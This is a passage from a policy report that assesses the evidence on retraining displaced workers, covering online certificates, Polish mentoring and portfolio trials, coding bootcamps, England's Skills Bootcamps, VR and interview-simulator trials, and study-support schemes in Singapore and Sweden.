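If the gain lasts, the course is clearly worthwhile for the 35-year-old, but the 50-year-old and the government together barely break even. Without income support, someone who started after about age 53 would not recover the lost pay before retiring.

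If the gain ends after eight years, age makes no difference, because both workers have more than eight years of work left. The 35-year-old could retrain again at 45, but a second course on the same terms would lose money too. Income support makes the course worthwhile for the worker because the government bears the loss.

If the 50-year-old took the $36,000 job at once, the government would pay her the maximum wage insurance of $10,000 over two years. Supported training would be worth about as much to her if its gain faded, but it would cost the government $45,000.

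The result is very different for someone who would otherwise not work, like many of the injured Danes. A 50-year-old in that position gives up no pay to study. If a two-year course gets her a job paying $36,000 a year, she earns $540,000 by the time she is 67. Long retraining for older workers is therefore easiest to justify when they have little chance of finding another job without it.

Studying part time, as Jacobson and colleagues recommend, would also avoid most of the cost. If the 50-year-old took the $36,000 job and spread the course over four years of evenings, she would give up no pay. If she managed to finish the course while working full time, a lasting gain of $7,500 a year from age 54 to 67 would be worth $97,500 before discounting.

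## Online courses, certificates and coding bootcamps

By studying in the evening, a displaced worker can keep most of the pay she would lose by retraining full time, and online courses make this possible almost anywhere. Online courses also cost far less per learner than classroom programmes, but there is less evidence that they lead to jobs. The two most informative experiments tested help with getting hired for people who had already learned the skills. England runs a large public bootcamp programme but has not published a comparison of its participants with a control group.

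### What gets cheaper online and what doesn't

The average training place in Anthropic's review cost about $13,000. Coursera, one of the largest platforms for online courses, charges $29 to $99 for a certificate from a single course and $39 to $79 a month for a longer series (Athey and Palikot, 2024, *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*). Online courses can also reach far more people, because recording a lecture costs the same whether 100 people watch it or 100,000. Athey and Palikot counted about 880,000 learners who finished Coursera courses in only four fields between September 2022 and March 2023. By comparison, Per Scholas has trained roughly 31,000 people in its whole history. But almost all the Coursera learners had finished a single course or a short guided project, and only about 1% had earned a professional certificate.

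Online courses are also easier to schedule. The hypothetical bookkeeping clerk could start one the week she lost her job, without waiting for a college term, and continue it in the evenings after taking work at a call centre.

She would still need practice, someone to correct her mistakes and an employer willing to interview her. Putting lectures online does little to reduce the cost of providing these, because a tutor can still mark only so many assignments a week and persuading local firms to consider beginners takes as long as before.

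Online courses are also easy to drop out of, particularly if nobody notices. The best-known completion rates come from *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), in which Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente studied the massive open online courses (MOOCs) run by Harvard and MIT. In 2017–18, about 3% of all those who enrolled finished, compared with 46% of those who paid for a verified certificate. Many who enrol for free only want to look around, so the gap doesn't prove that paying makes people finish. The figures are also old, and platforms seldom publish newer ones. In England's Skills Bootcamps, which provide teachers and promise many learners a job interview, 71% of those who started in 2023–24 finished.

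### Showing a certificate to employers

Everyone in Athey and Palikot's Coursera trial had already finished a course in business, computer science, data science or information technology, and either lived in a developing country or had no college degree. The researchers randomly chose half of them to receive up to two reminders to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile, with a button that did so in two clicks. The control group had to copy and paste a link instead.

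About 37,000 of these learners had given Coursera a link to their LinkedIn profile, and the researchers checked those profiles in September 2023, eight to 12 months after the draw. The reminders had raised the share displaying the certificate by 2.8 percentage points. They had also raised the share reporting a new job by one point, from 17.3% in the control group, and the share reporting a new job in technology or management by 1.2 points, from 12.7%.

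Athey and Palikot estimate that displaying a certificate raised the chance of finding a technology or management job by 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 59. They use the same kind of division that converts the effect of an offer into the effect of training, which assumes that the reminders worked only by getting certificates onto profiles. An effect that large is hard to believe when only 13% of the control group found such jobs. The reminders also included a question about whether people wanted to boost their careers, which may have prompted some to apply for jobs. Any jobs they found that way would inflate the estimate.

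The reminders may also have led people to update their profiles with jobs they would have had anyway. Athey and Palikot therefore repeated the calculation using only jobs that began at least four months after the draw. The effect on technology and management jobs was smaller, at 0.7 points, but still statistically significant. The other parts of the treated learners' profiles were also no fuller than the control group's. However, a "new job" could be a new position with the same employer, so some of the gains may be promotions.

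The trial is good evidence that making a certificate visible helps a little. It can't show whether the courses taught anything useful, because both groups had taken one. It also can't show whether a displaced worker should enrol, since many people who enrol never finish. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of other applicants, since the reminders gave nobody a new skill. The learners also had little in common with a long-serving American clerk. Of those with LinkedIn profiles, 85% lived in developing countries, and they had three years' work experience on average.

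### Mentors and portfolios for women in Poland

A certificate shows that someone passed a course, but a portfolio lets an employer see their work. Hiring managers at 12 Polish technology firms told Athey and Palikot that they doubted generic online certificates but that practical projects could change their minds about a candidate. The researchers used this advice to design an online programme called Challenges. They tested it alongside an older mentoring scheme run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women into technology jobs. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women in Technology* (Athey and Palikot, 2022, revised January 2026) describes both trials.

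In the mentoring trial, 151 senior women in the industry each picked two applicants, and a draw decided which of the two they would mentor in weekly meetings for four months. In the Challenges trial, a draw among 425 applicants decided who could take a series of six assignments in web programming or app design. Industry practitioners set realistic assignments and experts gave feedback, so that participants finished with a complete project to show employers.

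| | Mentoring | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main results | 298 | 384 |
| Technology job within a year, offered a place | 61% | 38% |
| Technology job within a year, control group | 46% | 27% |
| Effect on having a technology job | +15 points | +11 points |
| Effect on having any new job | +8 points, not significant | +7 points, not significant |
| Effect on having a technology job, under five years' experience | 0 | +28 points |
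| Effect on having a technology job, over five years' experience | +20 points | 0 |
| Cost per participant | Not given (mentors volunteer) | About $15 |

Challenges cost $15 a place, or about $130 for each additional woman in a technology job. The average programme in Anthropic's review spent around $520,000 for each additional person in work. The comparison is unfair to the ordinary programmes because the Polish women already had the technical skills. Applicants had to declare advanced proficiency in the software they would use, which had already taken money or time to acquire.

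Both schemes increased women's employment in technology more than their employment overall. About half of the mentoring effect came from women who would otherwise have taken a job outside technology. Such moves still matter for redeployment because technology workers in Poland earned nearly three times the national median.

The results by experience are the most relevant to a displaced worker in mid-career. Portfolios helped women with short work histories but had no detectable effect for those with more than five years of experience, while mentoring showed the opposite pattern. Mentored women added about 53 LinkedIn connections on average and the Challenges group added none, so Athey and Palikot suggest that experienced women mainly lacked contacts. The subgroups are small, and the exact figures could easily change in another trial. But if the pattern holds, the $15 programme would be the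 wrong one for a clerk with 15 years at one firm. Mentoring would suit her better, but it is harder to expand because it depends on volunteers, and one earlier round drew over 1,000 applications for 150 places.

Assigning applicants to the two schemes by predicted benefit could make both more effective. Athey and Palikot estimate that, with 15% of applicants in each scheme, this would help people get technology jobs 4.3 months sooner on average, compared with 2.3 months if places were assigned at random.

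### Tests of coding bootcamps

Coding bootcamps have a harder task than either Polish scheme because they try to turn beginners into employable programmers, often in three or four months. They often advertise their graduates' salaries. The Pursuit Fellowship in Queens, New York, gives low-income adults about a year of training followed by three years of coaching. Entrants earned $19,000 on average and graduates earned $90,000, according to an article on MDRC's website. This comparison has no control group, and only the first figure includes people who didn't finish.

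Pursuit charges nothing up front. Graduates who earn above a threshold repay a percentage of their salary for several years, which protects students whose course doesn't lead to a well-paid job. The Russell Sage Foundation describes this arrangement and notes that nobody has rigorously evaluated the programme. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe their experiments in advance, lists a trial that would offer places at random to qualified applicants. The economists Lawrence Katz, David Autor and Matthew Notowidigdo planned to follow the applicants' earnings for five years, according to WorkRise, a research network on economic mobility. Pursuit (2025) published lessons from designing the trial, but no results have appeared.

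The most useful American evidence comes from LaunchCode, a nonprofit that combines a programming course with an apprenticeship. *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships* (2025) used applicants' entrance exam scores to estimate that being accepted raised their earnings and their chance of working in science or technology. A second analysis compared similar people who had completed different parts of the programme, and attributed most of the gain to the apprenticeship. That conclusion is less certain, because firms presumably chose apprentices partly for qualities missing from the data. But it fits the results of sector programmes, where contact with employers seemed to matter as much as the teaching.

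A course's design also affects how many people finish. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* compared LaunchCode's standard bootcamp with a version for women. Participants in the women's version were about twice as likely as similar people on the standard one to complete both the course and the apprenticeship.

Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak randomly offered women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá places on a part-time coding bootcamp, with a scholarship for most of the fee (*Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*). They measured skills and employment shortly after the course ended, which is too early to tell whether a change of career lasts. The World Bank ran a randomised trial in Medellín and focus groups in Beirut and Nairobi, and concluded that bootcamps may affect employment.

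### Whether employers still want beginners who can code

All these results come from a job market that was better for new programmers than today's. The Polish women applied in late 2021, when pay in the country's technology sector was rising by 9% a year, and Athey and Palikot stopped tracking them in mid-2023. More than a quarter of the Challenges control group found technology jobs without any help.

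The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used American payroll records, found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Whatever the cause, bootcamp graduates face the same shortage of junior jobs.

AI may also have made portfolios less convincing. In 2022, a working app was good evidence that an applicant could program. Anyone can now get an AI system to write a simple app, so an employer may want to see the applicant explain or change the code in person. This should be less of a problem for apprenticeships, because the employer watches the person work. Pursuit has responded by setting up an AI Jobs Institute, but earlier results for coding courses can't show whether a course built around AI will lead to jobs.

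### England's Skills Bootcamps

England's Skills Bootcamps are the largest public test of short courses of this kind. They are free, last up to 16 weeks and are open to adults aged 19 and over, and they also cover construction, engineering and lorry driving. Courses run online, in person or as a mixture, but the official statistics don't give the share for each. Learners who are neither self-employed nor sponsored by their employer should be guaranteed a job interview at the end.

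The table gives results for 2023–24 from the Department for Education's *Skills bootcamps starts, completions and outcomes*. The number of starts in the last row is an estimate from the published percentage.

| Learners | Starts | Completed | Positive outcome, as a share of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60,410 | 71% | 47% |
| Construction | 6,820 | 83% | 69% |
| Digital | 24,200 | 65% | 31% |
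| Not in paid work at the start | 23,600 | 68% | 35% |

The relevant figure for a displaced worker is the 35%, not the 66% that the department also reports for everyone who completed. A positive outcome can be a new job, new responsibilities in an existing job, or new opportunities for someone already self-employed. The rate of positive outcomes is 40 percentage points higher among learners whose employers sponsor them to train for their current work than among other learners.

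The interview guarantee has often failed. CFE Research's *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps 2022–23 (Wave 3) Completions and Outcomes Report* (2025) surveyed 546 participants. Just over half remembered hearing about a guaranteed interview when they applied, but only 24% had been offered one or had one scheduled. Some interviews may have come later. Of those who found a new job, one in ten credited the interview. Providers received 35% of their fee only after showing that a learner had finished and, where the guarantee applied, had been offered an interview. This gave them a reason to arrange interviews, though not necessarily useful ones. Some participants on digital courses complained of too few interviews relevant to their field.

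CFE Research also surveyed 289 people who had applied unsuccessfully. Among participants, 60% had a new job title and 51% reported higher income because of the course. Among the unsuccessful applicants, 33% had a new job title and 33% had a higher income. The applicants are not a proper control group, because only about 3% of those contacted gave usable answers, and 8% of them were self-employed, compared with 39% of participants.

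The Polish mentoring trial shows that comparing participants with rejected applicants can be misleading. Mentored women were 32 percentage points more likely to get a technology job than applicants the mentors had rejected, but only 15 points more likely than applicants turned down by random draw. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from how the mentors chose applicants. Skills Bootcamp providers may select less carefully than the mentors did, but the survey does not show how much of the gap the courses caused.

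CFE Research's *Adult learning and skills* mentions that the London School of Economics conducted a separate impact evaluation, which may contain a better estimate, but its results do not appear to be public. Until they are, Stephen Evans of the Learning and Work Institute is right that nobody knows how many participants "might have found work without the bootcamp", as he told FE Week, a newspaper for the training sector.

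The government has continued to expand the programme. It announced £132 million for 2025–26, on top of £100 million for construction courses, according to FE Week's *Bootcamp job interviews treated as tick box exercise third year participants say*. In a parliamentary answer, a minister said that local areas were getting more control over the courses and referred to the 2023–24 data for results (UK Parliament, *Basic Skills*, 2026). The Department for Education plans to publish final figures for 2024–25 this winter.

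### When a cheap course is the better buy

A course with a small effect can still be good value if it costs little. Suppose an English council has £800,000 to spend on displaced workers and can buy places on either of two courses. In this example, the figures are invented and only people who finish gain anything.

| | Online course | Classroom course |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per place | £100 | £8,000 |
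| Places the budget buys | 8,000 | 100 |
| Share who finish | 10% | 80% |
| People who finish | 800 | 80 |
| Rise in yearly pay for each finisher | £400 | £2,000 |
| Total rise in yearly pay | £320,000 | £160,000 |
| Rise in yearly pay per £1 spent | 40p | 20p |

The online course produces twice the total gain per pound spent, even though each finisher gains only a fifth as much as a finisher of the other course. If its completion rate fell to 5%, the two courses would be equally good value. At the 3% recorded for open courses at Harvard and MIT, each pound spent on it would produce a gain of only 12p.

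Enrolment matters just as much. If only 1,000 displaced workers in the area are willing to start an online course, 100 people finish and the total gain is £40,000. If the council has already paid for 8,000 places, the gain is 5p for each pound spent. If it pays only for the places people use, the gain is still 40p per pound, but the 100 classroom places would have produced four times the total gain.

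The council's accounts also leave out the learners' time. If each of the 7,200 people who quit had spent ten hours on the course, their time would have been worth £864,000 at £12 an hour, more than the whole budget. And £400 a year makes little difference to someone whose pay has fallen by £9,000.

Paying for more support can make an online course better value. If spending another £100 per learner on tutoring doubled the cost of a course but raised its completion rate from 10% to 30%, each pound spent would add 60p instead of 40p. Doubling the cost improves value only if it more than doubles the number who finish.

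### AI tutors and automated career advice

AI might provide some of that support much more cheaply. A tutor based on a language model can explain mistakes at any hour, and a similar career adviser could tell the clerk which local jobs use her existing skills. However, no trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report whether either tool gets unemployed adults into work, or to measure how online courses affect displaced workers' employment. Trials that measure only what people learn would not show whether they find jobs.

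The closest large experiment predates today's chatbots. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (2022), Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues studied a French website that used jobseekers' personal data and labour market information to give them search tips and suggest occupations and places to try. The researchers encouraged a random group of the trial's roughly 212,000 participants to use the site. Users adopted some of the tips, but the researchers found no effect on employment over the next 18 months.

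A chatbot can answer questions and revise its advice, so it may do better than that website. Testing a chatbot would be fairly cheap. A job centre or course platform could offer it to a random half of its users, much as Coursera did with its reminders, and compare the two groups' later earnings in tax records.

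## Virtual reality training and simulated job interviews

Immersive training lets people practice skills that a lecture can only explain, such as welding, in a simulated setting, using a virtual reality (VR) headset or an interactive simulation on a screen. People seem to learn some tasks about as well this way as with real equipment. It is much less clear whether the practice helps them get jobs. The main trials that measured employment tested a simulator that teaches people to answer interview questions, and none recruited displaced workers.

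### A welding lesson in a headset

Koçak, Saygın and Türk (2025), in *Utilizing VR Technology in Foundational Welding Skill Development*, describe a lesson they built for a consumer headset. The learner attaches a ground clamp to the virtual workbench and enters the thickness of the metal. She sets the voltage, the wire speed and the flow of gas that shields the weld, then switches on the machine and puts on gloves and a helmet. A warning appears if she chooses a wrong setting, and she can't start welding without the gloves and helmet. As she welds, the software tracks the torch's angle, speed and distance from the metal, so she can correct a mistake at once.

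She can repeat all this as often as she likes without burning herself or using up steel. *Blending Realities* (Alhajri et al., 2025) gives much the same reasons for using VR in welding courses. A job centre in a small town might also have room for a few headsets, though not for a welding workshop.

Twenty beginners took the lessons over two weeks. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 45.3 to 85.1 out of 100, and their accuracy in setting up the machine rose from 28.7 to 92.3. But the study had no comparison group, and beginners would probably have improved a lot with a textbook and a few hours at a real machine.

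These scores are evidence that people learned the task in the simulator, but they don't measure whether people can do it at work or whether they get and keep a job. For example, someone who handles a virtual torch well may struggle with a real one, and a good welder may live where nobody is hiring welders.

### From the simulator to real metal

The evidence on whether skills carry over from VR is fairly encouraging. Kaplan, Cruit and Endsley (2020), in *The Effects of Virtual Reality, Augmented Reality, and Mixed Reality*, pooled studies of this question from several fields and found that training with these technologies worked as well as the usual methods. They concluded that it is most useful where the usual methods are too dangerous or expensive.

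In one of the better trials, *The Effect of Virtual Reality Technology on Welding Skill Performance*, Wells and Miller (2020) randomly divided 101 students at Iowa State University into four groups. One group practised welding on real metal for 30 minutes and another on a VR simulator for the same time. The other two spent 15 minutes on each, in opposite orders. Each student then made three real welds and chose their best, which three certified inspectors scored out of 100.

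The VR group averaged 80.2 and the group that practised on real metal averaged 74.4. Students who switched from VR to real metal averaged 76.2, and those who switched from real metal to VR averaged 67.8. These differences were not statistically significant, and the type of practice explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

The gap between the first two groups is about a third of a standard deviation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 points worse with VR to 15 points better, so VR practice is unlikely to have been much worse than real practice. This result is for a simple weld after half an hour, though, and 69% of the students had welded before, so some may have had little left to learn from either kind of practice.

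Results for health care, which offers many more openings than welding, are less certain. *Effects of virtual reality-based simulation education for nursing students* pooled ten studies of practical nursing skills and estimated the effect of VR at 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.47 to 0.82), so VR could be moderately worse than the alternatives or much better. Simulations of whole situations had a clearer benefit, of 0.42 standard deviations, but their advantage over simulations of single skills could easily be due to chance.

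How effective virtual training appears also depends on what it is compared with. *Vocational Training in Virtual Environments for People With Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a systematic review, found that virtual training produced better results than no training in all four assessments that compared them, but better results than another form of training in only one of four.

There is less evidence about performance at work. The Iowa students made their test welds within minutes of practising, and neither welding study followed its trainees into a job. *WeldAR* (2026) cites a review that found most VR training systems lack evidence that the skills they teach transfer to real work. Welders adjust their movements to the look of the molten metal, the sound of the arc, the heat and the glare, so people trained on a simulator often have to readjust when they start on real equipment.

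If VR only matches ordinary practice, a course that adopts it should produce roughly the same modest results as an ordinary course. The gain would then come from lower costs or from offering the course in places that have no workshop.

### An interview simulator on a screen

Virtual Reality Job Interview Training runs on an ordinary computer, despite its name, and does not teach any occupation. SIMmersion, a software company, developed it with Matthew Smith of the University of Michigan, who later led the largest of the trials described here that measured employment. *Improving Employment and Reducing Recidivism among Prison Offenders* (Smith, 2025) explains how the training works.

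The user fills in an online form to apply for one of eight jobs, such as stock clerk, at a fictional company. A filmed actor plays the hiring manager, and the software chooses her questions based on the form and the user's earlier answers. She is friendly at the easiest level and stern at the hardest. The user picks each reply from a list and can say it aloud into a microphone. An on-screen coach gives a thumbs up or down. Afterwards the user gets a score out of 100 and a transcript that marks good replies in green and bad ones in red.

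Interview practice might well help the displaced bookkeeping clerk, who may not have had an interview for 15 years, but it wouldn't qualify her to be a network technician.

### The prison and mental health trials

Smith's trial took place in two Michigan prisons, where 101 men close to release were learning trades such as carpentry, machining and welding. Researchers randomly assigned 66 of them to use the simulator as well, while the other 35 received only the prisons' usual training and job-search help. Both groups learned a trade, so the trial can't show whether trade training works.

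*An RCT of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training* reports a trial of 90 people in Chicago who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. All were getting help from employment specialists who try to place people in ordinary jobs quickly. The researchers randomly assigned 54 to use the simulator as well and 36 to continue as usual.

The confidence intervals and the last row of the table are calculations from the published employment figures.

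| | Prison trial | Mental illness trial |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 6 months after release | 9 months |
| Employed, with the simulator | 82.3% | 43% |
| Employed, without it | 73.5% | 28% |
| Difference | +9 points, not significant | +15 points, not significant |
| 95% confidence interval | −9 to +26 points | −5 to +35 points |
| Odds ratio after adjustment | 3.76 | 3.03 |
| One-sided p-value after adjustment | 0.032 | 0.027 |
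| Smallest effect the trial could reliably detect | About 21 points | About 29 points |

Employment was higher among simulator users in both trials, but each result is also consistent with the simulator having no effect or slightly reducing employment. Among the 96 men in the prison trial whose outcomes were known, 51 of the 62 who used the simulator found work, compared with 25 of the 34 in the other group.

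The results are statistically significant only after adjustment for differences between participants, such as schooling, health and criminal record. Adjustment is legitimate and can make an estimate more precise, but here it more than doubled the estimate. The odds of employment (the number with jobs divided by the number without) were 51 ÷ 11 = 4.6 in the simulator group and 25 ÷ 9 = 2.8 in the other group, a ratio of about 1.7. The adjusted ratio was 3.76, which, taken at face value, would mean an increase in employment from 74% to about 91%.

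That is hard to believe because the model had 11 variables and only 20 men had no job. With so few men in that group, a model can fit chance patterns and exaggerate an effect. Both trials also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and so halve the p-value. On the usual two-sided test, the adjusted results would have p-values of about 0.06 and 0.05, both just short of significance.

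Smith's report is also inconsistent about the main result. Its results section gives the employment rates in the table, but its discussion section gives 80.6% and 67.6%. The published abstract, *A pragmatic randomized controlled trial of virtual reality job interview training* (2025), gives only the adjusted employment results and doesn't mention that the unadjusted comparison was not significant.

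In the Chicago trial, the benefit appeared only among clients who had spent at least 90 days in the employment service without finding a job, or had lost one within 90 days. Among them, 13 of the 25 simulator users found work (52%), compared with 4 of the 21 others (19%). Among clients newer to the service, simulator users did slightly worse than the others (34.5% against 40%).

People who keep failing to get jobs may be the ones who interview badly, which would explain this pattern. But the researchers defined the two subgroups after the trial had begun, because they had struggled to recruit and widened the entry rules. They had not predicted the result and say it needs replication.

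The evidence that people learn to interview better is stronger. In both trials, raters scored mock interviews recorded before and after the training, without knowing who had used the simulator. In the prison trial, the average score rose from 27.7 to 29.2 out of 45 among simulator users and fell from 28.8 to 27.7 in the other group. The Chicago trial also found a significant improvement. The gains are small, and an employer might not notice them.

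### What small samples can detect

Both trials missed their recruitment targets, partly because of the pandemic. The prison trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the simulator raised employment from 74% to about 95%. The Chicago trial needed a rise from 28% to about 57%. Ordinary training raises employment by two or three percentage points, so even five would be a remarkable result for a few hours of interview practice. Trials of this size would usually miss an effect that small. Any statistically significant estimate they did produce would probably be too high, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance in so small a sample.

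*Virtual Reality Job Interview Training and 6-Month Employment Outcomes* (2016), by Smith, Bell and colleagues, reports an earlier and even smaller trial. It compared 14 people with substance use disorders who used the simulator with 11 who did not. Two of the six researchers worked for SIMmersion. With groups this small, one more person finding a job raises the employment rate by 7 percentage points among the trainees or 9 among the untrained. If 5 of the 11 untrained people had found work, at least 13 of the 14 trainees would have needed to find work for the difference to be significant on a standard two-sided test.

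Small groups can also produce very large estimates. A trial of 32 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder found that the odds of a job offer within six months were 8.7 times as high for simulator users. *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*, a systematic review, rated the trial at high risk of bias.

Combining the trials would give a more precise estimate, but only for prisoners and people with serious illnesses. Many of them have to explain a conviction or a long absence from work, which the simulator lets them rehearse. A clerk who lost her job to software has an easier history to explain, so practice may help her less.

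### Headset programmes in job centres, colleges and jails

Headset training that teaches an occupation has weaker evidence on employment. Transfr, which supplies headset courses, works with colleges, workforce agencies and jails. In *Can VR Job Training Reduce Recidivism?*, an article on the company's website, Kimmer (2026) describes two jail programmes. A community college, a workforce board and the carpenters' union helped to run the first, and the union recruited 18 participants within six months. Because the union was a partner from the start, it might have recruited some of them without the headsets. At the second, 17 people graduated and 11 had been released, but Kimmer doesn't say how many found jobs.

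Kimmer says these results are "not controlled studies". She relies instead on a review by RAND, a research organisation, which found that people who took vocational training in prison were 28% more likely to have a job after release. That review covers prison education in general, so it can't show what virtual reality adds. Kimmer acknowledges that the employment result became less certain when RAND looked only at the best studies.

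*Five Jobs Ready for VR Training Today* (Dorsey Eden and Fernandez, 2024), from the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, claims that workers learn four times faster in VR than in a classroom and are 35% more confident in using what they learn. Neither figure measures whether workers found jobs. Meta, which sells VR headsets, supported the work.

Fernandez adds in *A New Age of Career Readiness* that people retain 75% of what they learn in immersive simulations, compared with 5% from lectures and 10% from reading. These percentages match the "learning pyramid", a chart that trainers have shared for decades with no traceable study behind it, so they are a poor basis for choosing a course.

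Her case studies are more specific. A heating and cooling firm in Pennsylvania had 25% fewer return visits to fix faulty work after it trained technicians in VR, and a manufacturer in Illinois saved $7,200 per machinist on induction. These results, if accurate, are useful to employers, but they concern people who already had jobs. The firms may also have changed other things at the same time.

Fernandez acknowledges that many studies test students in classrooms and that few company case studies look at which skills people gained. She recommends that any federal spending on the technology come with rigorous evaluation. Neither she nor Kimmer reports a study that randomly offered headset training to displaced workers and then checked whether they had jobs.

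### A trial that could settle the question

A useful trial would recruit displaced workers at job centres who want to enter one trade, such as welding, and randomly assign them to three groups:

- job-search help only
- job-search help and a welding course with practice on real equipment
- the same help and course, with half of the practice in a headset

Comparing the last two groups would show what the headset adds, and comparing the first and third would show whether the whole course works. The main outcome would be whether people have a job one year after the course ends, measured from official earnings records so that people who don't answer a survey are still counted. The researchers should also track earnings for several years and ask people about their occupation, to find out how many were redeployed.

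The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the employment rates in the two groups being compared, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the latest federal survey, 66% of long-serving displaced workers were employed. To detect a rise to 71%, the trial would need 7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.2059) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,350 people in each group and 4,050 in total, 40 times as many as in the prison trial.

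If only 80% of those offered a course enrolled, the effect of the offer would shrink to four points, and each group would need about 2,100 people.

Headset training could also be worthwhile if it produced the same results as ordinary practice for less money. To show this, researchers would have to rule out a loss of, say, five points, which takes about 1,400 people per group. They should decide in advance whether they are testing for better results or equal ones, because a trial that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect one, as the Iowa study was.

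At $13,000 each, the 2,700 course places would cost about $35 million. A government could avoid most of that cost by leaving out the first group and running the trial among people who already planned to train. The trial would need fewer than 2% of the roughly 200,000 people who receive federal training vouchers each year, and the main extra expense would be headsets and software. This version could test whether the headsets improve the courses, but not whether the courses themselves work.

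The same people could enter a second draw for the interview simulator. Setting up the simulator cost about $20,000 in each Michigan prison. More than half of that was for computers, headphones and software, and job centres already have computers.

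## Training accounts and paid study leave in Singapore and Sweden

Most American training programmes take people who are already out of work or badly paid. Singapore and Sweden also pay adults to study while they still have a job, so that they can change occupation before software or a closure forces them to. Adults in both countries have been keen to take the money, but it is much less clear that the training moves them into new occupations. Sweden's scheme is too new to judge, and Singapore's best results come from a programme in which an employer hires the worker before the training starts.

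### What Singapore offers

SkillsFuture is Singapore's national adult training system. Citizens receive a course credit of S$500 (Singapore dollars) at age 25, and the government also pays up to 70% of the fees for courses that industry recognises. At 40, they receive another S$4,000 in credit and fee subsidies of up to 90%. The Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025) explains that people in mid-career finished their education long ago and, with families and jobs, give up more to study. The larger credit now covers about 7,700 courses, including about 140 added on 1 December 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *技能创前程进阶计划扩大范围 12月起新增140课程可用培训补助* (2026).

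The credit covers course fees but not living costs. Since May 2025, citizens aged 40 or over who study full time on certain long courses can also draw an allowance of half their average pay over the previous 12 months. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) set the allowance at between S$300 and S$3,000 a month. Since March 2026, people who keep their jobs and take a long course part time can get S$300 a month. Each person can draw the allowance for up to 24 months in their lifetime.

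A displaced worker has three main options:

- A SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme gives up to 12 months of training for a new field, along with help finding a job.
- The Career Conversion Programme reverses the order. An employer hires the worker first, and the government pays up to 90% of her salary while she trains, if she is over 40 or has been out of work for a long time.
- SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support pays people up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work.

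Jobseeker Support starts at S$1,500 in the first month and falls to S$1,000 by the third (Salim, *Over 1,000 Applicants Get Nod for Jobseeker Support Scheme*, 2025). The government restricts it to people who lost their jobs involuntarily, had earned S$5,000 a month or less, and don't live in an expensive home (*Factsheet on SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support scheme*). Officials rejected 60% of the first 7,200 applications, many because the applicant had not lost a job involuntarily (The Star, *Over 7,200 Singaporeans apply for Jobseeker Support scheme*, 2025).

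### What Sweden offers

Sweden's scheme, called transition study support, began in October 2022 as part of a bargain between unions and employers that gave employers looser rules on dismissal and workers help to retrain. According to Seim and Fredriksson (2024), the support replaces 80% of a student's pay, up to a maximum of 5,275 Swedish kronor a week in 2024. It is open to people who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, whether or not they are about to lose a job.

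From 2026, people can receive the Swedish grant from the year they turn 27 until the year they turn 63, but those in the last two years of that range get at most ten weeks (CSN, the Swedish agency for student finance). *Omställningsstudiestöd*, the government bill that created the scheme, limits support to 44 weeks of full-time study and adds an optional loan. The course can last up to 80 weeks, or longer for people aged 40 and over, under the act in Svensk författningssamling (2022), the Swedish statute book. A 45-year-old could therefore begin a three-year degree but would need another income for most of it.

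The act also requires that the course seem likely to strengthen the student's position in the labour market. *Omställningsstudiestödet* (Hjortsberg, 2025) describes a long dispute over what this means. CSN took it to mean an improvement on the person's current position. The unions and employers wanted people to choose for themselves, with advice from the transition organisations they run jointly. The difference matters for a bookkeeper who still has a secure job but wants to leave the occupation before it shrinks, because her current position may already be good.

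CSN could not cope with the demand. More than 47,000 people had applied by 2023, when there was money for almost 9,000, according to Omställningsfonden's *Längtan efter livslångt lärande* (2023). Hjortsberg blames the long waits on a rushed start, missing computer systems, complicated rules and a high share of applicants who didn't qualify. He expected that from 2025 CSN would begin giving answers before courses started. In 2026 the government asked CSN and the social insurance agency, which works out each applicant's income, to speed up the process. They replied that they had found no further cost-effective way to do so, according to Försäkringskassan's *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd* (2026).

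### What a 45-year-old would receive

Suppose an office worker aged 45 earns S$4,800 a month in Singapore, and another earns SEK 36,000 a month in Sweden. The table shows what each would give up and receive, before tax, using the Swedish maximum for 2024.

| | Singapore, full time for a year | Singapore, part time for a year | Sweden, full time for 44 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay given up | S$57,600 | None | SEK 365,500 |
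| Support received | S$28,800 | S$3,600 | SEK 232,100 |
| Share of lost pay replaced | 50% | Not applicable | 63% |
| Shortfall | S$28,800 | None | SEK 133,400 |

The Swedish worker gets 63% rather than 80% because of the weekly maximum. Only people earning less than about SEK 28,600 a month would receive the full 80%. She can borrow to cover part of the gap. Fees matter less in both countries. Public courses in Sweden are generally free, and in Singapore a 90% subsidy would reduce the fee for a S$30,000 course to S$3,000, which the worker's credit would cover.

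If the Singaporean lost her job and looked for another without studying, Jobseeker Support would pay her S$6,000 over six months, compared with the S$28,800 she would have earned at work. A colleague earning S$5,100 a month would get nothing. Displaced workers in Singapore therefore receive considerably more for studying full-time than for looking for a job, which could draw some people into courses they don't need.

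### Who uses the money, and for what

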